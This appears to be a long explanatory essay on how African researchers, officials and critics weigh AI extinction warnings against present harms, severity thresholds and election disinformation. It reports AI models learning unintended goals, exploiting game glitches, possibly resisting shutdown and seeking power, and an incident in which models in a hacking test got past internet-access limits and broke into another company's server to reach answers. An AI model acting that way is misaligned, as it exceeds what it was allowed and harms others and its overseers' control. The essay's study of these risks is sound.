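# African technologists in the global debate on AI risk, and how AI's effects on Africa differ

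## The global argument over AI risk and Africa's place in it

African founders, researchers, policy experts and officials disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most. Some worry about disasters that would kill people on every continent. Others are more concerned about lost jobs, automated decisions that nobody can appeal, foreign control of Africa's data, or being left without the technology. Human extinction became prominent in this argument in September 2026, when researchers leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On 24 September, in *Could AI threaten humanity?* (Adoyi, 2026), the Lagos technology publication TechCabal asked eight Africans whether AI "could eventually become a threat to humanity", even "to the point of killing us all".

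Eight people are too few to count as a survey. The phrase "could eventually" in the question also gives no date or probability, so someone might answer yes and still think African governments should spend their time on something else. The warnings that prompted the question were much more specific.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model absorbs vast quantities of data. In a post reported in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities and designs and trains its own successors with little human involvement. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it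 could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they conclude that they must get there first. He did not accuse the company of bad faith, but he thought that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or the companies slowed down together.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key people still working at Anthropic endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He called the risk from current models low, but said Anthropic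 did not yet have a plan for ensuring that a system more capable than people would obey its creators. Constantin (2026) reported further reactions in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. A senior Pentagon official rejected it all as a "doom loop".

By the middle of the month, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind with warnings of their own. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Chughtai feared that AI progress was outpacing alignment research, and Engels feared that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

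Hubinger's 10 per cent is an informed person's judgement, but nobody can check it against past cases because there are none. Motive also matters, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, an essay in the online magazine Africa Is a Country, called this "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour's main complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

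Coxon's circumstances fit the publicity theory badly. He told the news site Axios, as Constantin reported, that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks stayed, so they cannot give that answer. But a warning can be correct even if it serves the interests of the person who gives it. The charge of distraction needs separate evidence that attention to extinction takes attention away from other harms.

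South African readers got the news quickly. The technology site TechCentral ran an agency report, *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026), on 11 September, and Daily Maverick published Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) four days later. An editorial in the Johannesburg newspaper The Citizen, *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026), accepted Coxon's warning. It said that rogue AI systems could bring tragedy through power, transport and food supplies unless they were urgently reined in. The AI researcher Etienne Barnard was more measured. In October, his *Your AI isn't as smart as it sounds* (2026) told businesses that they needed a sharper standard than either doom or hype, and set out five questions to answer before using AI. All four pieces appeared in one country's press, and two came from news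 agencies, so they are little evidence of opinion in Nigeria, Kenya or Senegal.

African institutions had raised the subject before Coxon did. A year earlier, in *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), the Global Center on AI Governance announced an event on whether AI could override human control. The notice cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk between 1 and 99 per cent, a range so wide that it amounts to an admission of ignorance. The Center still concluded that Africa needed to take part in the debate because the consequences would be global.

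### What the terms mean, and why people fight over one of them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass death or economic collapse, with human extinction as the extreme case. In the September warnings, Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still take seriously the risk of an engineered epidemic or a long power grid failure.

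Everyone agrees that AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI, but people disagree about how broadly to define it. A narrow definition covers model risk, the danger that comes from what an AI model can do, such as deceiving people or helping an attacker. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes an example from African research. Darlington Akogo prompted an AI system called Moremi Bio Agent, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances, and concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse. The danger in this case comes from the model's capability, regardless of where the user lives.

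A wider definition of AI risk includes deployment risk, which comes from how a system is used and which institutions use it. One example is an automated refusal of a loan or benefit with no appeal, which even an ordinary model can produce. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) recounts a discussion in which the researcher Samuel Segun also included systemic risk, where AI speeds up job losses, weakens already fragile labour markets, or adds to environmental harm. Segun's example was tech-enabled outsourcing, a route to development that automation might close before African countries have got far along it.

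The disagreement over what "AI safety" means has practical consequences. If it means model risk, engineers can do much of the work by testing the model in any well-equipped laboratory. If it includes deployment risk, they also need to know about the clinic, bank or ministry that uses the model, and what happens to people when the system gets them wrong. But a term that covers poisons, loan refusals, unemployment and the water consumption of data centres doesn't help an official with a small budget decide where to begin.

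Governments began treating AI safety as a subject of its own in 2023, when they held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Several have since set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some are now called security institutes, and African researchers have proposed one for their own continent. Binding rules have come more slowly. The Straits Times noted that the United States had no federal law regulating AI models at the time of Coxon's resignation, although more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had asked the US government in July to support a coordinated slowdown. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August,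 then resumed under tighter controls. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. These companies' decisions also affect people in Accra or Kigali, who have no vote on them.

### Who counts as an African tech leader

The term "African technologists" covers founders, researchers and policy experts, both on the continent and in the diaspora. It includes Akogo and Segun, as well as investors who build companies, such as Yemi Keri in Lagos, who co-founded the investment network Rising Tide Africa. It does not include everyone published by an African outlet. Seymour's essay is part of the debate that African readers follow, but it is not evidence of what African technologists think. The group has probably been growing. According to the advocacy group African Liberty (2026),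 TechCabal counted 104 AI startups across Africa in 2022 and 207 in 2025, though these counts don't measure the companies' size or survival.

Presidents and ministers belong in a separate category because they speak for governments and usually have a programme to defend. At a town hall described in the United Nations' *Africa and Artificial Intelligence*, Nigeria's technology minister, Bosun Tijani, argued that training young people achieves little if the country cannot offer them the conditions to use their skills. He then pointed to a $2 billion investment in 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. His argument may well be right, but it also supports his own ministry's project. The organisers also played recorded comments from members of the public, and one speaker's biggest worry was whether Africa's leaders were ready to use AI for good.

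The same caution applies to talk of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's or region's practical control over the AI systems, data and infrastructure it depends on. Zawya, a business news site, quoted Cina Lawson, Togo's minister for digital transformation, as saying Africa should collect, protect and share data "without ever surrendering digital sovereignty". A founder who asks for sovereignty may want local customers and cheaper access to computing, while a minister may also want the state to have more power over data about its citizens.

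### Population, electricity, connections and languages

Africa is the second most populous continent, and for years it has had the fastest-growing number of internet users and the lowest share of people online. Growth is fastest there because most people have yet to connect. African Liberty blames the low share on decades of underinvestment in broadband, among other failures. Africa has 54 countries, and a continental average is a poor guide to whether a nurse in Togo or a student in Ethiopia can use a chatbot.

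Access matters to the argument about risk because AI can harm people who lack the means to use it. To benefit directly, a person needs electricity, a connection and usually a device. But a bank can use AI to score a farmer who has never been online, and AI can lead a client abroad to cancel a call-centre contract that a whole household depends on.

AI also adds to demand for the electricity it depends on, because compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, draws heavily on the local grid. In a July 2026 article listed on Africa Is Country's *AI* page, Awonusi Ayomide Jesudamilare warned that the electricity deals behind Africa's new "AI factories" may create private islands of power inside public systems. A country could then gain some sovereignty over computing while its citizens waited for reliable electricity. Segun's discussion in Cape Town raised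 a related fear about water in communities where it is already scarce.

Many African languages are "low-resource", meaning that little digital text or speech exists for training and testing AI in them. Even a language with millions of speakers may have little written material online. AI models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements that sound confident. According to the University of Cape Town account, scarce data in African languages makes such errors more likely, and the consequences are worse when users are in no position to doubt the answer.

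In arguments about work, outsourced services are call-centre, back-office and similar jobs done in one country for clients in another. Data work means labelling, rating and moderating content to train or check AI systems, so AI creates some of the demand for it. Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. A highly exposed worker might lose the job, or might keep it and get more done in a day, so exposure is not a forecast of job losses.

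### Four positions

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke, in another July essay on the Africa Is a Country page, described competing stories about Africa's AI future, from optimism about leapfrogging to warnings of a new extraction economy. Some people draw on more than one. In The Club of Rome's podcast episode *Africa's AI crossroads with Yemi Keri*, Keri called AI a potential "development equaliser" for farming, health care and education, and also pressed for African data sovereignty and home-grown cloud infrastructure. The four positions that follow therefore differ on what should come first, and a person can accept the facts behind all of them.

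Some argue that catastrophic risk is Africa's problem too, because a runaway AI system or an engineered disease would cross borders, and countries with weak health systems and small reserves would be the least able to cope. Others want governments and researchers to address the harm AI systems are already doing to workers, patients and applicants before they turn to disasters that may never come. A third group thinks missing out is the greater danger, because slow adoption would leave African countries poorer and without tools that could help their farmers, teachers and nurses. Critics of dependence worry most that foreign companies will own the models, data and compute that African economies come to rely on, and will set the terms for using them.

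## The view that catastrophic AI risk is Africa's problem too

Cecil Abungu has argued since 2023 that poorer countries, including African ones, should worry about AI catastrophes and try to prevent them. Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge who coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research and training group. The fullest version of the argument is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a December 2024 paper for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. In it, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that much more capable AI will probably arrive within a decade, that no country can keep it out, and that countries with weak institutions will suffer most from it. They conclude that those countries should try to influence the technology now, while companies are still building it. The "Global South" covers more than 130 countries, so anyone applying the argument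 to a particular one, such as Kenya or Senegal, needs to check that it holds there.

### What they expect of advanced AI

Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people do. In 2024 they expected the leading models to outperform humans at a variety of such tasks within five to ten years. They based this forecast on scaling, the observation that models improve as companies train them with more data and compute. They also expected these systems to pursue long-term goals, compare several plans and change course with little human help. As an example of an existing agent, they cited one that had ordered a pizza by phone. Agents have improved so much since then that the forecast now looks cautious, if anything.

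Their claim that developers may fail to control such systems is harder to establish. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, but people sometimes approve of the wrong thing, so the model may learn a goal that nobody intended. Abungu and colleagues point to AI systems that won games by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might resist being shut down, gather resources and eventually seek power, which they think could end in mass death or even human extinction. They argue for this in only a few paragraphs, mostly by citing other people's work. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) also argued little for the danger themselves, openly asking readers to take it as plausible before discussing what countries could do about it. Neither paper offers much to persuade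 a reader who finds loss of control incredible, but both explain why the danger, if it is real, concerns countries that don't build AI.

### Why the harm would cross borders

People can reach AI software over the internet, so if a government tries to block it, citizens will use virtual private networks, as many in China do. The government could try to slow down the data centres that run the models, but it would struggle to identify which ones to target, and they might be abroad. Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar to show how fast a technology can arrive. Less than 1 per cent of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44 per cent had it by 2020. In those years, online hate speech and disinformation made ethnic violence worse. The technology involved was social media rather than advanced AI, but Myanmar is a fair example of a technology spreading faster than a state could learn to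 oversee it.

African armies and rebel groups may be able to get AI weapons from others even if they lack the computing power and expertise to build them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all face accusations of supplying drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan, and a state with AI weapons could do the same. Armed groups can also adapt commercial drones or buy smuggled ones, and prices tend to fall. Biological weapons cross borders even more easily, because an infection spreads wherever people travel. Darlington Akogo's finding on biological misuse, which Research ICT Africa described, is one reason to take that danger seriously.

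Geography matters least for loss of control. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that Africa does not face its own kind of misalignment. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and much the same designs, so a model that learns to cheat on its target will do it in Lagos as well as in London. This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for researchers who want more safety work done in Africa. African languages and conditions may still expose a fault that stays hidden elsewhere.

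### Why weak institutions would make it worse

Abungu and colleagues describe six ways advanced AI could hurt poorer countries: mass death from an out-of-control system, lost income, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation and the crowding out of local cultures. Only some of these are catastrophic risks, and several are deployment risks.

The argument that catastrophic AI risk is Africa's problem too is strongest on war and repression. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons would let a small group attack on a scale that once took an army, and would let leaders wage war without a political backlash over dead soldiers. A dictator with such weapons would have less reason to fear that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Researchers have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists,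 politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. In many poorer countries the usual protections are weak, because data protection laws are missing or poorly enforced, courts are open to influence, and civil society groups are short of money.

There is much less evidence on manipulation. A survey found that people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, but South Africa is the only African country in that group. Abungu and colleagues add that less educated people are more likely to believe scientific misinformation, and suppose that the same "could largely be true" of manipulation by AI. This is possible, but they cite no study of AI manipulation in Africa.

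Ireri and colleagues explain the role of institutions by separating a hazard, which is the source of danger, from the vulnerability that lets it do damage and people's exposure to it. Their example is the global campaign to eradicate malaria, which the World Health Organization began in 1955 using much the same methods everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the disease was widespread and health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while money went to eradication. Health systems in the region are still weak. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. An engineered epidemic that Germany could contain might overwhelm a country with a third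 of the recommended staff. Few governments have prepared for AI risks either. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun and colleagues, found that only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

But the argument from weak institutions covers only catastrophes that leave survivors. If AI killed everyone, Norwegians would die along with Chadians despite having better hospitals. On extinction, Abungu and colleagues instead consider it especially unjust for people to die because of a technology that others built and mainly profit from, and they note that many ethnic communities in the Global South value care for future generations. Those are reasons for Africans to object, though they don't show that Africans have more at stake than anyone else. And if the worry is a shortage of nurses and electricity, a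 health ministry could reasonably spend its money on those, which would also help in an ordinary epidemic. People who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can accept everything in the malaria example and still hold that view.

### Whether African countries have any leverage

Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint study groups specifically on highly capable AI, include its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. They have less confidence in domestic rules on how people use AI. When they wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggested a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council and said the region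 needed its own experts.

One objection is that the companies have no reason to listen, because no African government can halt a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. Abungu and colleagues answered in the 2023 paper that poorer countries can matter in two ways. One is by having something to regulate. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres that train advanced models, supply the people who rate a model's answers during training, or have developers who can modify powerful models that companies release openly. But the main examples are India and Singapore, and most African countries can only hope to have this kind of leverage in the future. In the 2023 Global AI Index, which ranked 62 countries, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last.

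The other way is through international rules, and they have a good African precedent. In the 1990s a trade agreement called TRIPS required countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. AIDS was then killing people in South Africa and elsewhere who could not afford the medicines. Led by South Africa, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patents, and the African Group at the World Trade Organization proposed a special meeting on it. At Doha in November 2001, the members declared that they should interpret the agreement in a way that supports public health, and confirmed that a government could license other manufacturers to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. Countries without drug factories had to wait until August 2003 for a decision that let them import the cheaper copies.

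Doha shows that African states can change a global rule that powerful companies want to keep. But they had seats at the World Trade Organization, which works by consensus, they had allies such as Brazil and India, and everyone could see the harm. No equivalent body can tell an AI company to stop, and a catastrophe that has not happened is harder to campaign on than AIDS. African governments also wanted wider access to medicines, whereas limits on AI development could delay a technology that many of them want. Abungu and colleagues noted in 2023 that if poorer countries come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they may use what influence they have against restrictions. So Africans have some leverage, but it is mostly diplomatic, and governments may not use it for safety.

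### Ramaphosa's speech in New Delhi

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa raised the risks of AI with other leaders on 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, at a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. According to allAfrica's *South Africa: Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements* (2026), a report from Daily Maverick, he told them to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems. He listed the developers' warnings about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and, finally, systems "whose capabilities may become difficult for human beings to control". He asked BRICS to set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI.

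A second report on allAfrica, from the news site Scrolla, named two of the people Ramaphosa had in mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for outside checks, audits and government powers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said companies should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows. Ramaphosa pointed out that aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banks all have watchdogs. He also said AI could reduce poverty and improve medicine, education and farming, and that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly".

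The speech is good evidence that loss of control has become a respectable subject for an African head of state. He was repeating the developers' claims, which may be right or wrong, so the speech adds no evidence that the danger is real. He also spoke only for South Africa. African governments usually talk about AI as a means of development. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026, along with twelve national AI strategies and the African Union's, and describes more enthusiasm for adoption than attention to safety.

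China is a member of BRICS and the United States is not, so a BRICS body might gain access to Chinese models but would have no authority over Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies whose staff had raised the alarm. It could still publish assessments that smaller governments trust more than a company's own. But without access to unreleased models, its scientists would be testing systems the public already had.

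### The groups that train people, and who pays for them

Several small African groups train the kind of researchers a scientific body would need. ILINA runs a Junior Research Fellowship for recent African graduates, who take a seminar and then do a research project with a mentor. Its 2026 call, *Junior Research Fellowship*, offered a governance track and a technical one. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Abungu asked for money to pay each fellow $12,000 and cover travel. Most of ILINA's visible output is papers. All three people who wrote the 2023 paper were affiliated with ILINA, as were five of the nine who wrote the 2026 one.

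AI Safety South Africa, based in Cape Town, focuses on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI, according to the Manifund profile of its founder, Leo Hyams. In April 2026 it finished a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents and people can work together. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the program accepted ten fellows, about 1% of applicants, and more than 80 guests came to see their results. One project produced a test of whether AI agents share private information appropriately, and another produced a tool for exploring whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate.

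Of the eight countries the foundation names as places the fellows came from, only South Africa and Sudan are African. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives a cost of about $20,500 per fellow, or roughly $205,000 for ten. The organisers wanted to create a route into the field for African talent, but also a cheaper alternative to British and American research centres and an option for people who have trouble getting visas. So the programme does as much to establish Cape Town as a centre for international AI safety as to train Africans.

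The Equiano Institute has broader interests, and its work on AI governance does not by itself make it a catastrophic-risk group. Its founder, Jonas Kgomo, is a research engineer who studies how AI spreads, how governments should govern it and how technology affects economies, according to the Pulitzer Center's profile *Jonas Kgomo*. He is also developing a project called Fair Work Kenya.

Much of the money for this work comes from abroad, which leaves it open to the criticism that its agenda is foreign too. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral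 priority. Open Philanthropy said the grant was meant to expand the community working on global catastrophic risks. The Cape Town fellowship received money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Some people who do this work share the concern about where its ideas come from. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, who uses AI in poorly resourced health care, writes that the field is, with very few exceptions, a Western conversation and that its main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley.

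Foreign funding can determine which claims about AI get researched, though it can't make a claim false. A student who can get funding to study extinction but not loan refusals will probably study extinction. The critics are right about this, and African governments could change it by funding research themselves. The charge that African researchers simply repeat what their funders think is weaker. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists African AI policymaking first among seven topics and calls for primary data on what AI is doing in African countries, although it also calls for policy that fits "AI safety objectives". Some of the funding is also public, since the British and Canadian governments supported the work of one author, Jonathan Shock, on the 2026 paper. Shock belongs to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University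 of Cape Town set up with the Global Center on AI Governance, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. In the same 2026 paper, ILINA's researchers criticise how the frontier companies define a catastrophe.

### How large a loss counts as severe

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used similar figures. Ireri and colleagues object to the dollar threshold, comparing what a $200 billion loss would do to Kenya and to the United Kingdom. Kenya produces about $130 billion a year, so it would lose a year and a half's output and might need decades of international help. The United Kingdom produces about $3.6 trillion a year and would lose about 6 per cent of that, which it could largely cover through insurance and borrowing.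 The comparison wrongly treats foreign reserves as a disaster fund, but the loss would still be far larger relative to Kenya's economy.

They propose counting a loss as severe when it reaches 5 per cent of a country's annual output. In São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, that would be about $40 million. For deaths, they keep the companies' threshold of thousands over months and add one of hundreds within weeks. They based these thresholds on African disasters such as the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. The harm must also be sudden, which rules out a slow rise in unemployment, and must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI.

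The companies' threshold would also be much lower if it were scaled to an African economy. The lowest sum that "hundreds of billions" can mean is $200 billion, which is about 0.67 per cent of annual US output, rounded to $30 trillion. The same share of Kenya's output is about $870 million. For Rwanda, which produces roughly $15 billion a year, it is about $100 million. A disaster that cost Rwanda $100 million would hurt it as much, in proportion, as a $200 billion loss would hurt the United States, but it would have to be 2,000 times larger to reach the companies' threshold.

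| Country | Annual output (rounded) | $200 billion as a share of output | Loss equal to 0.67% of output | Loss equal to 5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 trillion | 0.67% | $200 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 5.6% | $24 billion | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 154% | $870 million | $6.5 billion |
| Rwanda | $15 billion | 1,333% | $100 million | $750 million |

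In the last two columns, Kenya's threshold is $870 million if it gets the same treatment as the United States and $6.5 billion under the 5 per cent rule. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact level is debatable. A fixed percentage also gives an odd result for the largest economies, since a $1 trillion loss in the United States would not count as severe. Their objection is much weaker against the laws of California and New York, which set the threshold at $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of Kenya's output and about 7 per cent of Rwanda's.

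A company could reply that its threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous capabilities, not to measure a country's losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how to set such thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Analysts write out scenarios, estimate how much harm would happen without AI and how much more AI would add, and then look for test scores that show when a model is capable enough to add it, which the developer monitors. A model that can help a novice make a deadly pathogen crosses the threshold wherever the victims would live. The companies' definitions also count deaths in Kigali the same as deaths in Boston. A threshold of 5 per cent of output would therefore change very little for engineered diseases and loss of control.

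The reply works less well for cyberattacks. Suppose an attack on a national payment system cost Kenya $6.5 billion. Analysts looking only for $200 billion disasters would leave it out of their scenarios. Yet a model might be able to carry out such an attack long before it could do comparable damage to the United States. Adding up expected harm in dollars also understates the harm to poor countries, because the same disruption destroys fewer dollars there.

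Some scales do measure severity, so the reply about capabilities doesn't defend them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, classed a financial loss of between $100 million and $10 billion as "severe", one step below "catastrophic". A loss equal to everything São Tomé and Príncipe produces in a year, about $822 million, would not count as catastrophic on the financial part of that scale.

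Developers could deal with most of this by keeping their capability tests and adding scenarios in which an attack ruins one small economy but barely affects the rest of the world. They would not need to write a separate threshold for every African country.

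## The view that harms already happening should come first

Developers could add all of those African scenarios to their tests and still miss many of the ways AI hurts people in African countries. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo argued that a model can pass every test of its dangerous abilities and still cause harm when it is used in a different society. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She wrote the piece in July, after governments had met in Geneva for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By her account, the safety session dealt with how to make national rules compatible and did not discuss what counts as safety.

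### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo thinks most international safety work is about model risk, while many of the harms that Africans experience come from deployment risks, which arise after a system leaves the laboratory. Her examples include credit scoring that quietly shuts out informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and medical translation in languages that nobody tested.

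Suppose a woman in Nairobi sells vegetables for cash. She applies for a loan from a lender that scores applicants with a model trained on data from salaried borrowers. She has no payslips, so the model gives her a low score, and the lender refuses her without giving a reason or a way to complain. Laboratory tests would not reveal the problem, because the model may predict repayment very well for people like those in its training data.

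Orembo argues that safety rules usually rely on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, and journalists who expose failures. In a country without these, a company's transparency report may change nothing, because its usefulness depends on someone reading it and acting on it.

Orembo calls these harms existential for the people who suffer them because of their "slow violence", a phrase the literary scholar Rob Nixon popularized for damage that builds up gradually and out of sight. A family that loses its credit may lose its stall a few months later, and no newspaper will report it. She makes a fair point about how badly slow harms can hurt, but Evan Hubinger's estimate was about everyone dying, and a country can still notice and repair a harm that ruins a hundred thousand households. To decide which danger should come first, an official would need to know how many people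 the slow harms reach, and she gives no figures.

Her examples are also types of system, with no named lender or welfare office. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Samuel Segun and his co-authors, describes one credit case, in which lending software in South Africa learned from data that excluded black women and then rejected more of their applications. The paper calls the account anecdotal. Some of these harms can also happen without AI. A government can exclude people with an ordinary identity database, and a welfare office can refuse appeals on paper. Automation makes it easier to treat a million people this way, but the remedy is often a right of appeal, which a country could introduce without any AI policy.

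Some people who care about these harms would rather not call them safety problems. According to the University of Cape Town's account of the discussion where Segun set out his broad definition, Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its power to criticize when it becomes part of safety. The worry is that officials will treat a political problem as a technical one. For example, if a ministry wants to cut its welfare rolls, better software will help it do so.

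### Whether extinction warnings serve the companies

Orembo thinks the dangers of frontier models are legitimate and deserve serious attention. Other critics believe that talk of extinction does harm because it helps the companies whose staff engage in it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued this in March 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. She and three colleagues wrote that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds, and that the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems. They pointed to exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, talk of a machine escaping control shifts blame from its owner to the machine.

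In her 2020 essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, argued that Western technology firms present their commercial expansion in Africa as help. The essay is more about power than extinction, but its argument gives readers who accept it reason to distrust a company that calls AI terribly dangerous and also claims to be the right company to build it.

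*The extinction pitch* makes much the same case in an African outlet, though its author, Richard Seymour, is a writer from Northern Ireland. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers say a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, and then mistakenly treat the want as a real cause that could lead the model to seize power.

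Seymour applies this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The models had worked out that a server there held the answers, and they got around the limits on their internet access to reach it. He concludes that nothing went rogue, because OpenAI had set them a hacking task. But the models broke into another company's real server, and OpenAI's relaxed safeguards are not enough to explain that. People who worry about loss of control fear this kind of result, in which a system pursues its assigned task by means its developers failed to prevent. It can harm others this way whether or not it has an inner life.

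The claim about who benefits is harder to dismiss. Seymour notes that apocalyptic talk has not hurt AI companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. That could mean that fear sells, or that investors ignore the warnings and look at revenue. The warnings also invite regulation, which most companies dislike, although a large one may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Gebru is right that companies are responsible for what they build, but that doesn't make what they build harmless. Anyone who distrusts what companies say about present harms has good reason to want outsiders to check their models for dangerous abilities as well.

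### Kenya's 2022 election

The case for putting present harms first depends on those harms being real and on AI contributing to them. Writers on AI in Africa often cite elections as proof, and two come up repeatedly. One is Kenya's 2022 election, when AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false narratives and worsened ethnic tensions, according to Segun and his co-authors. Their footnote cites the BBC's *Kenya elections 2022*, a fact-check from the month before the vote.

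The BBC's journalists did find altered audio from a rally for Raila Odinga. A trade union leader asked the crowd whom they would vote for, and they shouted "Baba", Odinga's nickname. Someone replaced this with chants of "Ruto, Ruto, Ruto", for his rival William Ruto. A TikTok account posted the result, and a blogger who supported Ruto shared it on Twitter. The journalists exposed the fake by comparing it with livestreams of the rally. They don't mention AI, bots or ethnic tension, and anyone with ordinary editing software could have dubbed the chant. The other fakes they described were a bogus post from a German university and a forged degree certificate.

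*Disinformation and misinformation during Kenya's 2022 election* (Agbele, 2023) gives a similar account of the campaign. Campaign teams paid bloggers perhaps $10 to $15 a day, and politicians bought off the administrators of Facebook and WhatsApp groups. People recirculated a 2017 photograph of Odinga receiving medical care as if he had just collapsed. Some posts did incite ethnic violence, which supports that part of the claim. Agbele describes AI as a tool for tracking false posts rather than spreading them. One project using AI found false information in about 15 per cent of the posts it followed, rising to 20 per cent in the week of the Supreme Court's ruling on the result. Some campaigners misspelt words to keep such tools from detecting their posts.

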